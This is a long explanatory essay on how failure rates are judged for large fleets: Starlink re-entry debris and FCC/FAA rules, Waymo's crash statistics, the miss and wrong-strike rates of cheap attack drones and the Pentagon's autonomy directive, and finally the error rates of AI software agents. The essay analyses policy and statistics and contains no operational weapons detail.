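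In 2019 the US government issued guidelines advising large constellations to limit their cumulative casualty risk, but it gave no number. In 2020 the FCC asked for comments on casualty risk and other questions about debris (Federal Register, 2020). The FAA reports that companies with large constellations, or plans for them, generally preferred a limit on each satellite, while other commenters preferred a limit on the total. By September 2023 neither agency had set a limit on the total. The FAA said it could write its own rule but would not do so if the FCC acted first.

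### SpaceX's objection

More than 85 percent of the projected risk came from Starlink, SpaceX's internet satellites. Aerospace had assumed that each satellite would leave about 3 square metres of casualty area, while SpaceX had told the FCC that nothing dangerous would reach the ground. In October 2023 SpaceX called the FAA's claims "preposterous, unjustified, and inaccurate", KEYT reported. According to AVweb's *SpaceX Denies Public At Risk From Starlink Debris*, the company complained that the analysis relied on a 23-year-old NASA study of Iridium satellites, which were "not even built to be fully demisable" (able to burn up completely).

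The FAA's report had already stated that the increase in risk would be minimal if SpaceX was right, and it recommended checking whether it was.

The evidence available in 2023 could not settle the question. Jonathan McDowell, an astrophysicist who tracks spacecraft, said that more than 350 Starlink satellites had come down without reports of debris reaching the ground, according to *SpaceX counters FAA claims that its reentering Starlink satellites could hurt*. But at Aerospace's estimated risk, 350 re-entries would cause about 0.02 casualties, so the absence of injuries is consistent with either view. Most fragments would also fall into the sea or land unnoticed.

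In August 2024, somebody found a 2.5-kilogram piece of aluminium on a farm in Saskatchewan, Canada. SpaceX engineers traced it to the lid of a modem housing on a Starlink satellite. Starlink reports that NASA's and the European Space Agency's standard software had predicted this part would burn up. A rocket fault had left the satellite in too low an orbit, and it never made contact with ground controllers. It did not tumble as retired satellites normally do, so it broke up lower in the atmosphere than the software predicted. Starlink says this is the only fragment known to have survived contrary to predictions, and it has since corrected its models.

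The company's position has also become less absolute, and it now predicts that about 5 percent of the mass of one of its current types of satellite could survive. Most of this would be tiny pieces of silicon from the solar cells, landing with far less than 1 joule of energy. It puts the casualty risk from the latest version at less than 1 in 100 million, partly because it steers satellites so that any debris falls in the open ocean. Starlink says it has done this successfully many times but is still working on making the method robust when a satellite's steering fails.

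The table shows how much depends on which figure is right. SpaceX had over 10,200 satellites in orbit by August 2026, according to the FCC's *Erratum* (2026). If each lasts five years, about 2,000 will eventually re-enter each year. The largest fleet in the table is SpaceX's proposed system of up to one million satellites for AI computing. SpaceX would retire about 200,000 of those each year. About 40,000 would burn up in the atmosphere, according to *SpaceX's orbital data centers would create a new category of e-waste*, and SpaceX might move the other 160,000 farther from Earth.

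| Fleet | Re-entries a year | Expected casualties at 1 in 10,000 each | Expected casualties at 1 in 100 million each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One satellite | 1 | 0.0001 | 0.00000001 |
| Starlink at its 2026 size | About 2,000 | 0.2 | 0.00002 |
| FAA's scenario for 2035 | 9,800 | 0.98 | 0.0001 |
| Proposed computing satellites | About 40,000 | 4 | 0.0004 |

If the claim of 1 in 100 million is correct, even the largest fleet would injure somebody only once in 2,500 years, and a fleet limit on casualties would be unnecessary. But nobody can confirm the claim by counting injuries, because the zero-failure rule would require about 300 million re-entries without a casualty. The claim rests on computer models and on tests in which SpaceX heats components in plasma chambers. The lid in Saskatchewan showed that a standard model can be wrong, and an error about one part would apply to every satellite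 that carries it.

### Satellites that fail before disposal

Operators cannot steer an unresponsive satellite around other objects or control where it comes down, so international guidelines call for a disposal success rate of at least 90 percent, and possibly higher for large constellations. The FAA calculated that if all 12 constellations only just reached 90 percent, more than 5,000 satellites could fail in orbit. It also reported that the industry as a whole had not yet reached that rate. SpaceX replied that its success rate was above 99 percent, according to Tesla North's *SpaceX Challenges FAA Report on Falling Debris Risks from Satellites* (2023).

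The latest figures broadly support SpaceX. TechSpot reports that 260 Starlink satellites re-entered between December 2025 and May 2026, and that the company retired another 349 that had yet to come down. SpaceX (2026) told the FCC about one disposal failure in those six months, on 29 March. Scientific American's *SpaceX Starlink satellite suffers mysterious ‘anomaly’ in orbit* describes a satellite that appeared to have blown to pieces, which may be the same one. One failure against 260 re-entries is a rate of about 0.4 percent, with an upper confidence bound of about 1.8 percent.

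Three more satellites failed between 3 and 14 June 2026, after the reporting period ended. SpaceX suspects a hardware problem in all four cases and says it has removed "sensitive components" from future designs. Four failures among more than 10,000 satellites is a very low rate, but three happened within 12 days and led to the same remedy, which could mean that the satellites share a weak part.

SpaceX also lists two retired first-generation satellites that it had lost contact with and that had not re-entered. It does not count them as disposal failures and does not explain why. They may already have been low enough to fall soon.

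SpaceX's licence requires it to send the FCC an additional report if the whole first-generation fleet has three or more disposal failures within a year. The company has declared two. If it also classified the other two satellites as disposal failures, the total would be four and it would have to send the report.

This rule is much stricter than the 90 percent guideline. About 350 first-generation satellites are re-entering each year, so a 90 percent success rate would allow about 35 failures. The threshold also stays at three however many satellites SpaceX adds. But reaching it only obliges the company to write a report.

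For its second-generation satellites, SpaceX must report "failed satellite object years", the number of failed satellites multiplied by how long each will stay in orbit. This is similar to multiplying duds by the years before clearance. Of the two satellites that failed in June, one fell after 22 days and the other should take about 0.81 years, so the fleet's reported total is 0.81. The total is small because the satellites fly low. A dead satellite in a higher orbit can stay there for decades.

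SpaceX also tries to retire satellites before they fail. In 2024 it began bringing down many early satellites after finding a common fault in a few of them. The company accepts that it will destroy many satellites that would have kept working.

SpaceX has tightened its limit on collision risk as its fleet has grown. The industry usually moves a satellite when the chance of a collision exceeds 1 in 10,000. If a fleet ignored 10,000 encounters a year, each just below that threshold, it could expect about one collision a year. SpaceX moves its satellites at 3 in 10 million, which would reduce the expected number to 0.003. Its satellites made about 207,000 such manoeuvres in the six months to May 2026.

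In 22 cases, a satellite did not reduce the risk as intended. Most involved poor information about the other object. Three occurred because Space-Track.org, a website through which operators receive collision warnings, was temporarily unavailable. Such an outage can affect every operator that depends on the site, however good its satellites are.

### The rules in 2026

SpaceX's application for a million satellites has revived the argument over total failures across a fleet. The Secure World Foundation, which works on the safe use of space, praises SpaceX's record in its *Comments on SpaceX's Orbital Data Center Application* (2026) but points out that 99 percent successful disposal would still mean up to 10,000 failures. It asks the FCC to assess the system as a whole and to approve it in stages, requiring SpaceX to meet clear benchmarks before each expansion.

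SpaceX's *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026) cites more than 20,000 satellite-years of experience and, as of March, only one inactive satellite in orbit. The company says it plans to deploy the new system in phases, mainly to monitor effects on the atmosphere. It also calculates that the satellites would occupy only 0.005 percent of the space between altitudes of 500 and 2,000 kilometres. This figure is weak evidence about collisions, because the number of close encounters also depends on how many objects cross the same orbits and how fast they move.

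On 22 July 2026 the FCC adopted new satellite rules, Part 100, to replace the Part 25 rules that had contained the 1 in 10,000 limit. It also asked for comments on further changes, according to DLA Piper's *FCC overhauls space and satellite licensing process* (2026). Supporters of a fleet limit therefore have another chance to argue for one.

### How many miles prove that a car is safe?

A satellite company can compare its fleet with a fixed number, but developers of driverless cars usually compare theirs with human drivers. Human drivers kill people so rarely per mile that a short test can't provide a useful comparison.

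*Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the American research organisation RAND, applies the zero-failure rule to driverless cars. American drivers were then causing about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A driverless fleet would have to cover about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

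Measuring the fatality rate would take much longer than showing that it was below a limit. To estimate it to within 20 percent, researchers would need to observe about 96 deaths, because halving the percentage error takes four times as many deaths. At the fatality rate of human drivers, 96 deaths would be expected in 8.8 billion miles, which the same hundred cars would take about 400 years to drive. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove their cars safe by test driving alone before putting them on sale.

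Ten years later, one company, Waymo, has almost reached the smaller distance. By June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. They drove those miles as taxis, so passengers and other road users were exposed to the risk while the company was still gathering the evidence.

### What Waymo's record shows about injuries

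Waymo compares its crashes with the number that human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The counts in the table are calculated from the differences and percentages Waymo publishes. The intervals are calculated here as if crashes were independent and the human rate were known exactly.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected with human drivers | Reduction | 95 percent confidence interval |
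|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | About 183 | About 1,024 | 82 percent | 79 to 85 percent |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | About 80 | About 437 | 82 percent | 77 to 85 percent |
| Serious injury or death | About 3 | About 58 | 95 percent | 85 to 99 percent |

The newest peer-reviewed version of the comparison, published in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025, covered 56.7 million miles. It found 85 percent fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries and 92 percent fewer pedestrian crashes, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. Waymo employees did that research, and the company publishes the later figures. But Waymo must report its crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, and other researchers can download the data and repeat the calculation.

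Waymo compares its cars with everyone who drives a passenger vehicle in these areas, including people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. It excludes motorways and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also assumes that about a third of human injury crashes are never reported to the police, and raises the human rate to account for them. It makes no such adjustment for serious injuries or crashes that set off airbags, where the reductions are just as large, so unreported crashes cannot explain the result.

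The choice of benchmark could have more influence. Human drivers have about four times as many serious-injury crashes per mile in San Francisco as in Phoenix. Even if Waymo had used the Phoenix rate everywhere, it would have expected about 27 serious crashes, nine times as many as it had. The company cannot adjust the benchmark for the time of day, and its service areas get little snow.

In a study by the insurer Swiss Re with Waymo, Waymo's cars had 92 percent fewer injury claims over 25 million miles than human-driven cars in general, and 90 percent fewer than recent human-driven models. This suggests that the difference isn't simply due to Waymo's cars being newer.

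The benefit varies with the type of crash. Waymo had 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with about 93 expected, and 88 rear-end crashes with injuries, compared with 169 expected. A car that obeys every rule can still be hit from behind, and Waymo counts these crashes regardless of who was at fault. It does not publish its own view of who was at fault.

Waymo's fleet total also combines results from every version of its software. The total is good evidence that the service has reduced injuries so far, but a bad update could make the cars less safe than their average under earlier versions. Waymo says it relies on a separate assessment before each release to decide whether the software is safe enough.

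### What it cannot yet show about deaths

Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result. Its count of crashes causing serious injury or worse includes fatal crashes, so at most about three can have been fatal. The table shows the highest rate compatible with each possible number of fatal crashes.

| Fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles | Upper confidence bound per 100 million miles |
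|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 |
| 1 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 2.32 |
| 3 | 2.86 |

Even with no fatal crashes, the bound would be just above the 1.09 deaths that Kalra and Paddock used. That benchmark is rough for Waymo because it covers motorways and country roads. It also counts deaths, while Waymo counts its vehicles involved in crashes. A local benchmark could be higher or lower.

There are good reasons to expect fewer deaths. Waymo's cars have no drunk drivers and don't speed, and crashes violent enough to open an airbag have become much rarer. Waymo also simulated fatal crashes that had happened in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. But simulations of human crashes leave out crashes that only a driverless car would cause, and a few of those could matter a great deal because deaths are so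 rare.

### One fault in thousands of cars

In December 2025, Waymo recalled the software in about 3,000 cars because it could let them pass stopped school buses with flashing red lights. The Austin school district had recorded around 20 such cases since the summer, some of them after Waymo sent out a first update meant to fix the problem. Waymo said nobody had been hurt.

Human drivers also pass stopped school buses, but each makes the mistake separately. Every Waymo car running the same software could misjudge the same situation, so correcting one car would not have fixed the others. Waymo's crash record did not show the problem because it leaves out cars that pass a bus without hitting anyone.

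Shared software also made the repair quick. Waymo could send a correction to the whole fleet without bringing any car to a garage, though this still counts as a recall under American law. Nobody could have replaced the badly designed arming screws in the American bomblets that were already lying in the desert in 1991.

A company that can correct faults is justified in accepting somewhat more uncertainty at the start, provided that it notices them early and the corrections work. The Austin cases show that the first correction may fail. An update that reaches every car overnight can also introduce a new fault across the whole fleet, so a cautious operator would install it in a small part of the fleet first.

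A single outside event can stop many cars too. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco, and many traffic lights went out. Waymo's cars treat a traffic light that is out as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request for staff to confirm the situation. Waymo said that so many cars sent requests at once that the responses were delayed. Cars stopped at junctions and blocked traffic, and Waymo suspended the service.

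Waymo said its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, so the failure rate per junction may have been low. But the delays happened together and the cars shared a backup. A team large enough for ordinary days can easily be overwhelmed when every car needs it at once. In a hypothetical fleet of 800 cars that each need one minute of help an hour, about 13 people can answer every request. If a power cut makes each car ask every five minutes, the company needs 160 people.

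Waymo's safety comparison includes a stoppage of its cars only if somebody crashes. A hundred cars that each block a street for an hour are a nuisance if they do it on different days, but can delay fire engines and ambulances if they all do it in the same hour during an emergency. A limit on crashes per mile does not distinguish between these cases. A city could instead limit how many cars may be stuck at one time, or require the operator to show in a drill that it can clear stuck cars from the streets within a set period.

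### No worse than a human

Comparing a machine with the human it replaces is attractive because it accounts for the harm people already accept. If Waymo replaces average drivers, its passengers and the pedestrians around them gain. A sober, attentive driver, though, takes on more risk by switching to a car that is only as safe as the average driver. Waymo has tested its software in simulation against an unimpaired driver who is watching the road, but it says it cannot calculate the crash rate of such drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

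A RAND study cited by Waymo found that introducing self-driving cars only slightly safer than human drivers would prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. Starting early may well reduce total harm, but the people injured by the first cars would not be the people saved. The injured might reasonably ask for generous compensation and for proof that the cars are improving.

A comparison per mile also ignores how much people drive. Whether Waymo's service reduces the total number of injury crashes depends on which trips it replaces. With 82 percent fewer injury crashes per mile, its cars could drive about five and a half miles for every human-driven mile they replaced before the total increased. But if a trip replaces a train journey or would not otherwise have happened, every mile adds some risk. Waymo says that total driving would have to rise by more than 80 percent before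 its service led to more crashes, but that is not the right test because it does not distinguish between these kinds of trips.

Satellites have no human driver to compare with. The closest equivalent would be the harm from the ground-based networks or data centres they replace, but that harm is much harder to measure and affects different people.

### A fixed probability or a cap

A fixed limit on each device's risk, such as 1 in 10,000 per re-entry, is easier to apply than a limit on the whole fleet. Every company faces the same requirement and can design for it before launch without knowing what its competitors will do. The operator gains most from this rule, because each new device brings it more revenue while the public bears the added risk. People who live beneath the orbits may never use the service, whereas car passengers benefit from the trip that puts them at risk.

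A cap on total harm protects the public as the fleet grows and gives a company that wants to expand a reason to make each device safer. It disadvantages companies that reach the cap, would-be customers, and new competitors if existing companies have already used up the allowance.

A cap on driverless-car crashes alone could do real damage, because it would keep people in more dangerous cars. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year. Over that distance, there would be about 35,000 crashes with serious injuries or deaths at Waymo's current rate, compared with about 670,000 at the rate for human drivers in the areas where Waymo operates. Neither total is a forecast, since city streets are not typical of the whole country. But a regulator who counted only driverless-car crashes might be tempted to stop the fleet long before it reached 35,000.

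Satellite debris does not replace a larger danger in this way, so a fleet-wide cap makes more sense for satellites. It would work best alongside the limit on each satellite, because otherwise a company with a small fleet could launch a few very dangerous satellites and still stay below the cap. In 2023 the Space Safety Coalition, an industry group, advised keeping the risk from each satellite below 1 in 10,000 and assessing the risk from the whole system every year, though it set no maximum for the total.

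### How could competitors share a cap?

The FAA listed several practical difficulties with an annual limit. A regulator would have to decide whether to allocate it in order of application or divide it equally among that year's applicants, and whether to use a rolling average over several years. It would also have to decide whether to count the risk in the year of launch or the year of re-entry, which nobody can predict accurately.

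These choices strongly affect competition. Suppose the cap is 0.1 expected casualties a year, and one company retires 2,000 satellites annually while another retires 200. If the large company applies first with a risk of 1 in 20,000 per satellite, it uses the whole allowance and its rival gets nothing. With equal shares, the large company has to reach 1 in 40,000. The small one needs only 1 in 4,000, so the limit on each satellite would be stricter for it than its share of the cap. Dividing the cap by the total number of satellites gives both companies a limit of 1 in 22,000, but this rewards whoever launches most, and any newcomer would make the limit stricter for everybody.

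The regulator could also sell allowances or let companies trade them. A company that steered its satellites into the ocean would need very little of its share and could sell the rest. This would reduce the risk where doing so was cheapest, but it would also let a rich company buy up allowances and keep competitors out. The regulator would probably have to limit how many allowances one company could hold and reserve some for new companies.

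Companies already accuse each other of trying to monopolise orbits. SpaceX's competitor Blue Origin asked the FCC to state in the licence for the million satellites that SpaceX had no exclusive right to any altitude. SpaceX replied that it had never claimed one, and that Blue Origin's sister company Amazon had spent years asking the FCC to keep others away from Amazon's satellites.

The regulator would have to settle how dangerous each satellite was before anyone could divide a cap. Aerospace's average is about 1 in 16,000, while SpaceX claims 1 in 100 million for its latest version, a risk more than 6,000 times lower. A year's re-entries from a fleet the size of Starlink would exceed the cap in this example at the first figure but use very little of it at the second. The FCC could require all applicants to use the same model, check it against recovered debris, and assign a higher risk to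 untested designs.

An American cap would also cover only part of the danger. The FAA has no authority over satellites that foreign companies launch from other countries, although debris from those satellites can fall on the United States. The FCC has somewhat more influence, because foreign operators need its permission to serve American customers.

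## What failure rates are accepted from cheap armed drones?

Unlike a satellite or a driverless car, an attack drone is meant to destroy a target, so it can fail by destroying nothing or by destroying the wrong thing. Small attack drones are the closest present-day successors to bomblets, because factories make them in very large numbers, each carries a small explosive charge, and most fly only once. In 2005 the Defense Science Board expected more precise weapons to "complement area attack munitions rather than replace them". Cheap drones now fill part of both roles, because an army can afford thousands of them and send each one after a particular target.

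Nobody can call back a bomblet, but a pilot watching live video from a drone can turn it away until the last moment. Other drones leave more to software, and Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes three examples. Early versions of the American Switchblade 600 could keep following a target the operator had selected, even after losing the radio link. The Altius, made by the American company Anduril, can find and track targets by itself, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator had to approve each attack. Russia deployed the V2U in February 2025, and it can reportedly find, choose and attack a target with no operator involved.

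The same drone can fall into more than one of these groups. A 2021 United Nations report described the Kargu-2 being used in Libya against convoys and retreating fighters without a data link to an operator, which led some analysts to call it fully autonomous. Its Turkish manufacturer disputes this and says that a person controls its strikes.

### Three kinds of failure

A drone can fail to reach its target because its battery dies, its radio link breaks or the weather worsens. It can come down without exploding, which leaves a live warhead on the ground. Or it can work as designed and hit a person or object that its operators did not mean to attack.

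A drone that loses its link and crashes in a field with its warhead intact has failed in both of the first two ways. The third failure hardly exists for bomblets, which don't choose targets. The Defense Science Board noted that it can matter as much to a mission as a faulty fuze. For people nearby, it is usually worse than a dud, which may never explode or may be cleared in time.

### How many drones hit their targets?

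Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, estimated in February 2025 that 60 to 80 percent of Ukraine's small piloted attack drones failed to reach their targets. The rate varied with the part of the front and the pilot's skill. Most drones that hit an armoured vehicle failed to destroy it. The estimate is rough because it comes from field research with Ukrainian units, not a published log of flights.

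Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak volunteer who served in a drone team in eastern Ukraine, published his team's figures in June 2025. The drone hit the right target and exploded in 43 percent of the team's flights. This figure excludes commanders' requests that the team turned down because of weather, technical faults or radio interference. Including them lowers the success rate to between 20 and 30 percent, which implies that the team turned down about a third to a half of all requests.

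One team's record is weak evidence about the whole front, and its precision depends on the number of flights. With 100 flights, a 95 percent confidence interval around 43 percent would run from about 33 to 53 percent. Jajcay also wrote that most flights were sent against targets that another weapon had already hit, so the share that achieved something new was much lower.

Both sets of figures measure how often drones succeeded against their targets. They don't show how many of the drones that failed left a live warhead behind, or how often a drone hit the wrong person. A hit rate also counts a deliberate attack on a civilian as a success if the drone hits him.

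### Why armies accept so many misses

The cost of one successful strike is the price of a drone divided by its success rate. For example, a $500 drone that succeeds 30 percent of the time would cost about $1,700 per success, while a $1,500 drone that succeeds 60 percent of the time would cost $2,500. An army on a fixed budget would therefore destroy more with the less reliable drone. Watling and Reynolds estimated that small drones accounted for 60 to 70 percent of the Russian equipment that Ukraine damaged or destroyed, even though many of the drones missed.

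An army can also make up for misses by sending more drones. If each drone has a 30 percent chance of hitting, nine drones have a 96 percent chance of at least one hit. This assumes that the drones fail independently, but fog or radio interference can stop all nine, in which case sending another wouldn't help.

The calculation omits what failed drones leave on the ground. At success rates of 20 to 40 percent, there are 1.5 to 4 failed drones per hit. If half of those left a live warhead, a share invented for illustration, there would be 0.75 to 2 duds per hit. An M864 artillery shell leaves 0.72 duds at a 1 percent failure rate and 1.7 at the Pentagon's figure of 2.35 percent. One shell is not equivalent to one drone hit, but drones could plausibly leave as many duds per successful attack as a weapon that more than 100 countries have banned. The 2008 treaty covers weapons that release submunitions,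 so it does not apply to a drone that flies alone with a single warhead, and neither does the Pentagon's 1 percent limit.

The United States buys drones on the same economic reasoning. In December 2025 the Pentagon announced Drone Dominance, a $1 billion programme to buy small one-way attack drones in several rounds. It planned to buy 30,000 drones at about $5,000 each in the first round and 150,000 at about $2,300 each in the last. Companies would compete in trials, with military operators flying their drones. The announcement set no limit on the share of drones that could leave behind a live warhead or hit the wrong target.

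The Pentagon is also setting up a new headquarters for such weapons, the Autonomous Warfare Command, which should begin work by October 2027. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) quotes a memo of 30 November that gives the command's mission as building "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" and "winning the cost exchange". The latter means destroying targets that cost the enemy more than the drones cost, so a drone that misses counts against this goal only by its price.

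### Why a wrong strike is different

When a drone misses, the army that launched it bears most of the loss. If it hits a bus, most of the harm falls on the passengers, and the drone's low price does not reduce that harm. A buyer who considers only the cost per hit may even make strikes on the wrong target more common.

In an invented example, 1,000 drones use software to decide whether a vehicle is a military target. Together they examine 1,000 military vehicles and 10,000 civilian ones. With a cautious setting, the drones attack 60 percent of the military vehicles and 0.1 percent of the civilian ones. With a looser setting, they attack 80 percent of the military vehicles and 1 percent of the civilian ones.

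| Setting | Correct strikes | Wrong strikes | Drones bought per correct strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 600 | 10 | 1.67 |
| Loose | 800 | 100 | 1.25 |

The looser setting cuts the cost of each correct strike by a quarter but produces ten times as many wrong strikes. It would still score better against a requirement that covers only hits.

The number of wrong strikes also depends on how many civilian vehicles each drone examines. If the software mistakes one in 1,000 civilian vehicles for a target, a drone that examines 20 has about a 2 percent chance of attacking one. A drone that examines 200 on a busy road has about an 18 percent chance. On a test range with no civilian vehicles, the same drone would never attack one. A wrong-strike rate per flight therefore means little unless the tester also reports what other objects the drone could have attacked.

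These tests can cost less than tests of bomblets because a crew can check which target the software picks without exploding the drone. Under the zero-failure rule, showing that the software makes no more than one mistake per 1,000 civilian vehicles takes 2,995 correct decisions in a row. The trials must also be independent, so repeated views of the same few lorries on a sunny day are not enough. Even software that passes could mistake an unfamiliar type of ambulance for a target, and every drone running it could make the same mistake.

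A pilot watching the video can catch some of these mistakes, though pilots also make their own. There seems to be no published comparison of how often each kind of drone strikes the wrong target.

### What American rules require

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The directive requires such weapons to undergo realistic testing "against adaptive adversaries" and to be robust enough to "minimize the probability and consequences of failures".

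The directive defines failure broadly, to include human error, software faults, enemy interference and unexpected battlefield situations as well as mechanical breakdown. But it says that minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". An unintended engagement is the use of force against people or things that commanders did not mean to attack, and includes too much damage to whatever is nearby. This focus on wrong strikes is the right priority, but the instruction to minimise failures does not clearly cover a live warhead left in a field.

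The Pentagon's rule on autonomous weapons covers who gets hurt but gives no number for an acceptable level. It makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing work on "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability", but no such thresholds appear to be public. The Pentagon has a figure for duds among bomblets, but that figure doesn't measure who gets hurt.

One reason to leave out a number is that the acceptable risk depends on the mission. A drone searching for ships far out at sea will encounter few civilians, while one over a town will encounter thousands. The directive allows for this difference by calling for testing to a standard "consistent with the potential consequences" of an unintended engagement. Without a number, however, outsiders cannot tell how demanding a weapon's test was.

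The directive relies mainly on approval by senior officials rather than a numerical failure rate. Three officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before the armed forces put them into use. They must also confirm that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. Reprogramming can protect people from the next drone, as an update does with driverless cars, but it can't undo a strike. A weapon needs a new review if a change to its software, targets or surroundings takes it outside what the officials approved.

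Many cheap drones will never go to these officials for review. Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets an operator has selected, are exempt from the review, as are some supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles. The directive as a whole excludes munitions an operator guides by hand, an exclusion that may cover the simplest piloted drones.

An operator can also select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks. Just Security points out that the limits of such a group are unclear. The directive does not specify whether drones that take 20 minutes to arrive may hunt for the tanks one by one if they have scattered by then. The longer the search lasts, the more vehicles the software must distinguish from the tanks the operator saw.

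Officials and outside experts also describe the directive differently. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written about the previous version, explained that it neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a "human in the loop". In June 2026, a Pentagon official said in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop". The 2023 text supports the first reading, because it sets out how to approve weapons that select and attack targets without further human action. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", which someone could exercise before launch.

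The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. Congress has since required the Pentagon to report any waiver within 30 days and explain why it was granted, according to AGORA, a database of AI laws. The reviews are mostly secret. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone through one. Human Rights Watch (2023) urged the department to make the reviews transparent and limit the waivers, and noted that the directive does not bind the CIA, which has also used armed drones.

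### The 2026 revision

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) calls for faster adoption of military AI, the removal of "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and AI that is reliable, robust and controllable. It defines reliability as performing "as required, without failure, under given conditions", but doesn't give a maximum failure rate either. The deadline passed in early September, but the 2023 version still seems to be the latest one available to the public.

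A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego warned Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in a letter that shorter testing could lead to attacks on friendly troops and civilians (Gallego, 2026). He added that an enemy might deliberately trick a hastily built weapon into such an attack, hoping that the host country would expel American forces. A failure rate from ordinary tests would be of little use against such an enemy, who would look for a situation in which the software fails and then recreate it.

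The same month, a Senate committee approved a draft defence bill that would write much of the existing review process into law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would also create a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. If the record also included the number of launches, it could supply the kind of combat data that the Pentagon never collected for bomblets. The bill would make the Pentagon's operational test office responsible for checking that the weapons work in realistic conditions. But the Pentagon had proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds, which would make thorough testing difficult just as it buys more kinds of drones.

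### The argument at the United Nations

Countries have debated autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty whose members failed to agree on a cluster munitions protocol in 2011. Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross has called for new binding rules. It wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users cannot adequately predict. For other autonomous weapons, it wants to limit the types of target and the duration, area and scale of use. It would also keep these weapons away from places where civilians are present and require human supervision.

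None of these limits requires an agreed failure rate, which is an advantage when nobody has measured the error rate in war. Halving the search area or the search time roughly halves the number of mistakes, whether the software mistakes one civilian vehicle in 1,000 for a target or one in 100. A limit on the number of drones works like a fleet limit.

The United States and Russia have argued that the existing law of war is enough. That law already forbids attacks on civilians and attacks that would do excessive harm to them, whatever the weapon. In a 2018 paper for the talks, the United States also argued that automation could reduce harm to civilians, citing munitions that destroy or deactivate themselves as one example. A drone that recognises a bus and turns away would be safer than a shell, and a strict treaty might keep armies using shells.

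The two sides disagree less than this suggests. The American directive requires an autonomous weapon to finish its attack within a time and an area that fit the commander's intentions, and otherwise to stop or ask an operator. But it lets the commander choose the time and the area, whereas the Red Cross wants outside rules to restrict that choice. A commander knows the battlefield better than anyone drafting a treaty could, but he also has the strongest reason to keep the weapon searching when its first pass finds nothing.

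Limits on a drone's search time and permitted area would be harder to verify than the limits in the cluster munitions treaty. An inspector can count and weigh the submunitions in a shell, but a drone's limits may be software settings, which an army can change after the inspection. Battery life caps the search time, and inspectors could check the actual search time and area from launch records if armies kept and shared them.

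By the middle of a review conference in Geneva in November 2026, 98 countries supported a binding agreement on autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. But any of the convention's 128 members can block a decision. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that diplomats could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) says Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report. The members agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling what it would contain or whether it would be binding.

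## Do the same calculations apply to AI software agents?

A software agent is an AI model that uses tools to take actions such as editing files, sending emails or issuing refunds. It usually looks at the result of each action before choosing the next. Running another copy requires computing time but no manufacturing. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists the AI company's latest model at $8 per million tokens (short pieces of text) read and $40 per million written. An action that involves reading 5,000 tokens and writing 500 would cost about 6 cents. One M85 bomblet costs roughly a thousand times as much, based on Dullum's price for an artillery shell.

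Suppose a company's agents take ten million actions a day and make one serious error per million actions. The expected number of errors is:

10,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 10 serious errors a day

If the errors are independent, a day without one will come about once in 60 years.

It takes about three million actions without a serious error to show with 95 percent confidence that the error rate is no higher than this. At 6 cents each, the actions would cost $180,000, much less than firing 10,000 bomblets. But somebody also has to check them, which would take one person about 25 working years at a minute per action.

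### Getting a task right every time

If an agent succeeds at a task with probability s on each independent try, the probability that it succeeds k times in a row is s^k. With a 97 percent success rate, it succeeds four times in a row 89 percent of the time, but 100 times in a row only 5 percent of the time.

Real results depart from this formula because some tasks are harder than others. One agent might always complete the same 90 percent of its tasks and always fail the rest, while another has a 90 percent chance on every task. Both score 90 percent on single tries. If each agent attempts every task ten times, the first gets 90 percent of the tasks right all ten times and the second only 35 percent. The first agent is also easier to work with, because its user can learn which tasks to give it.

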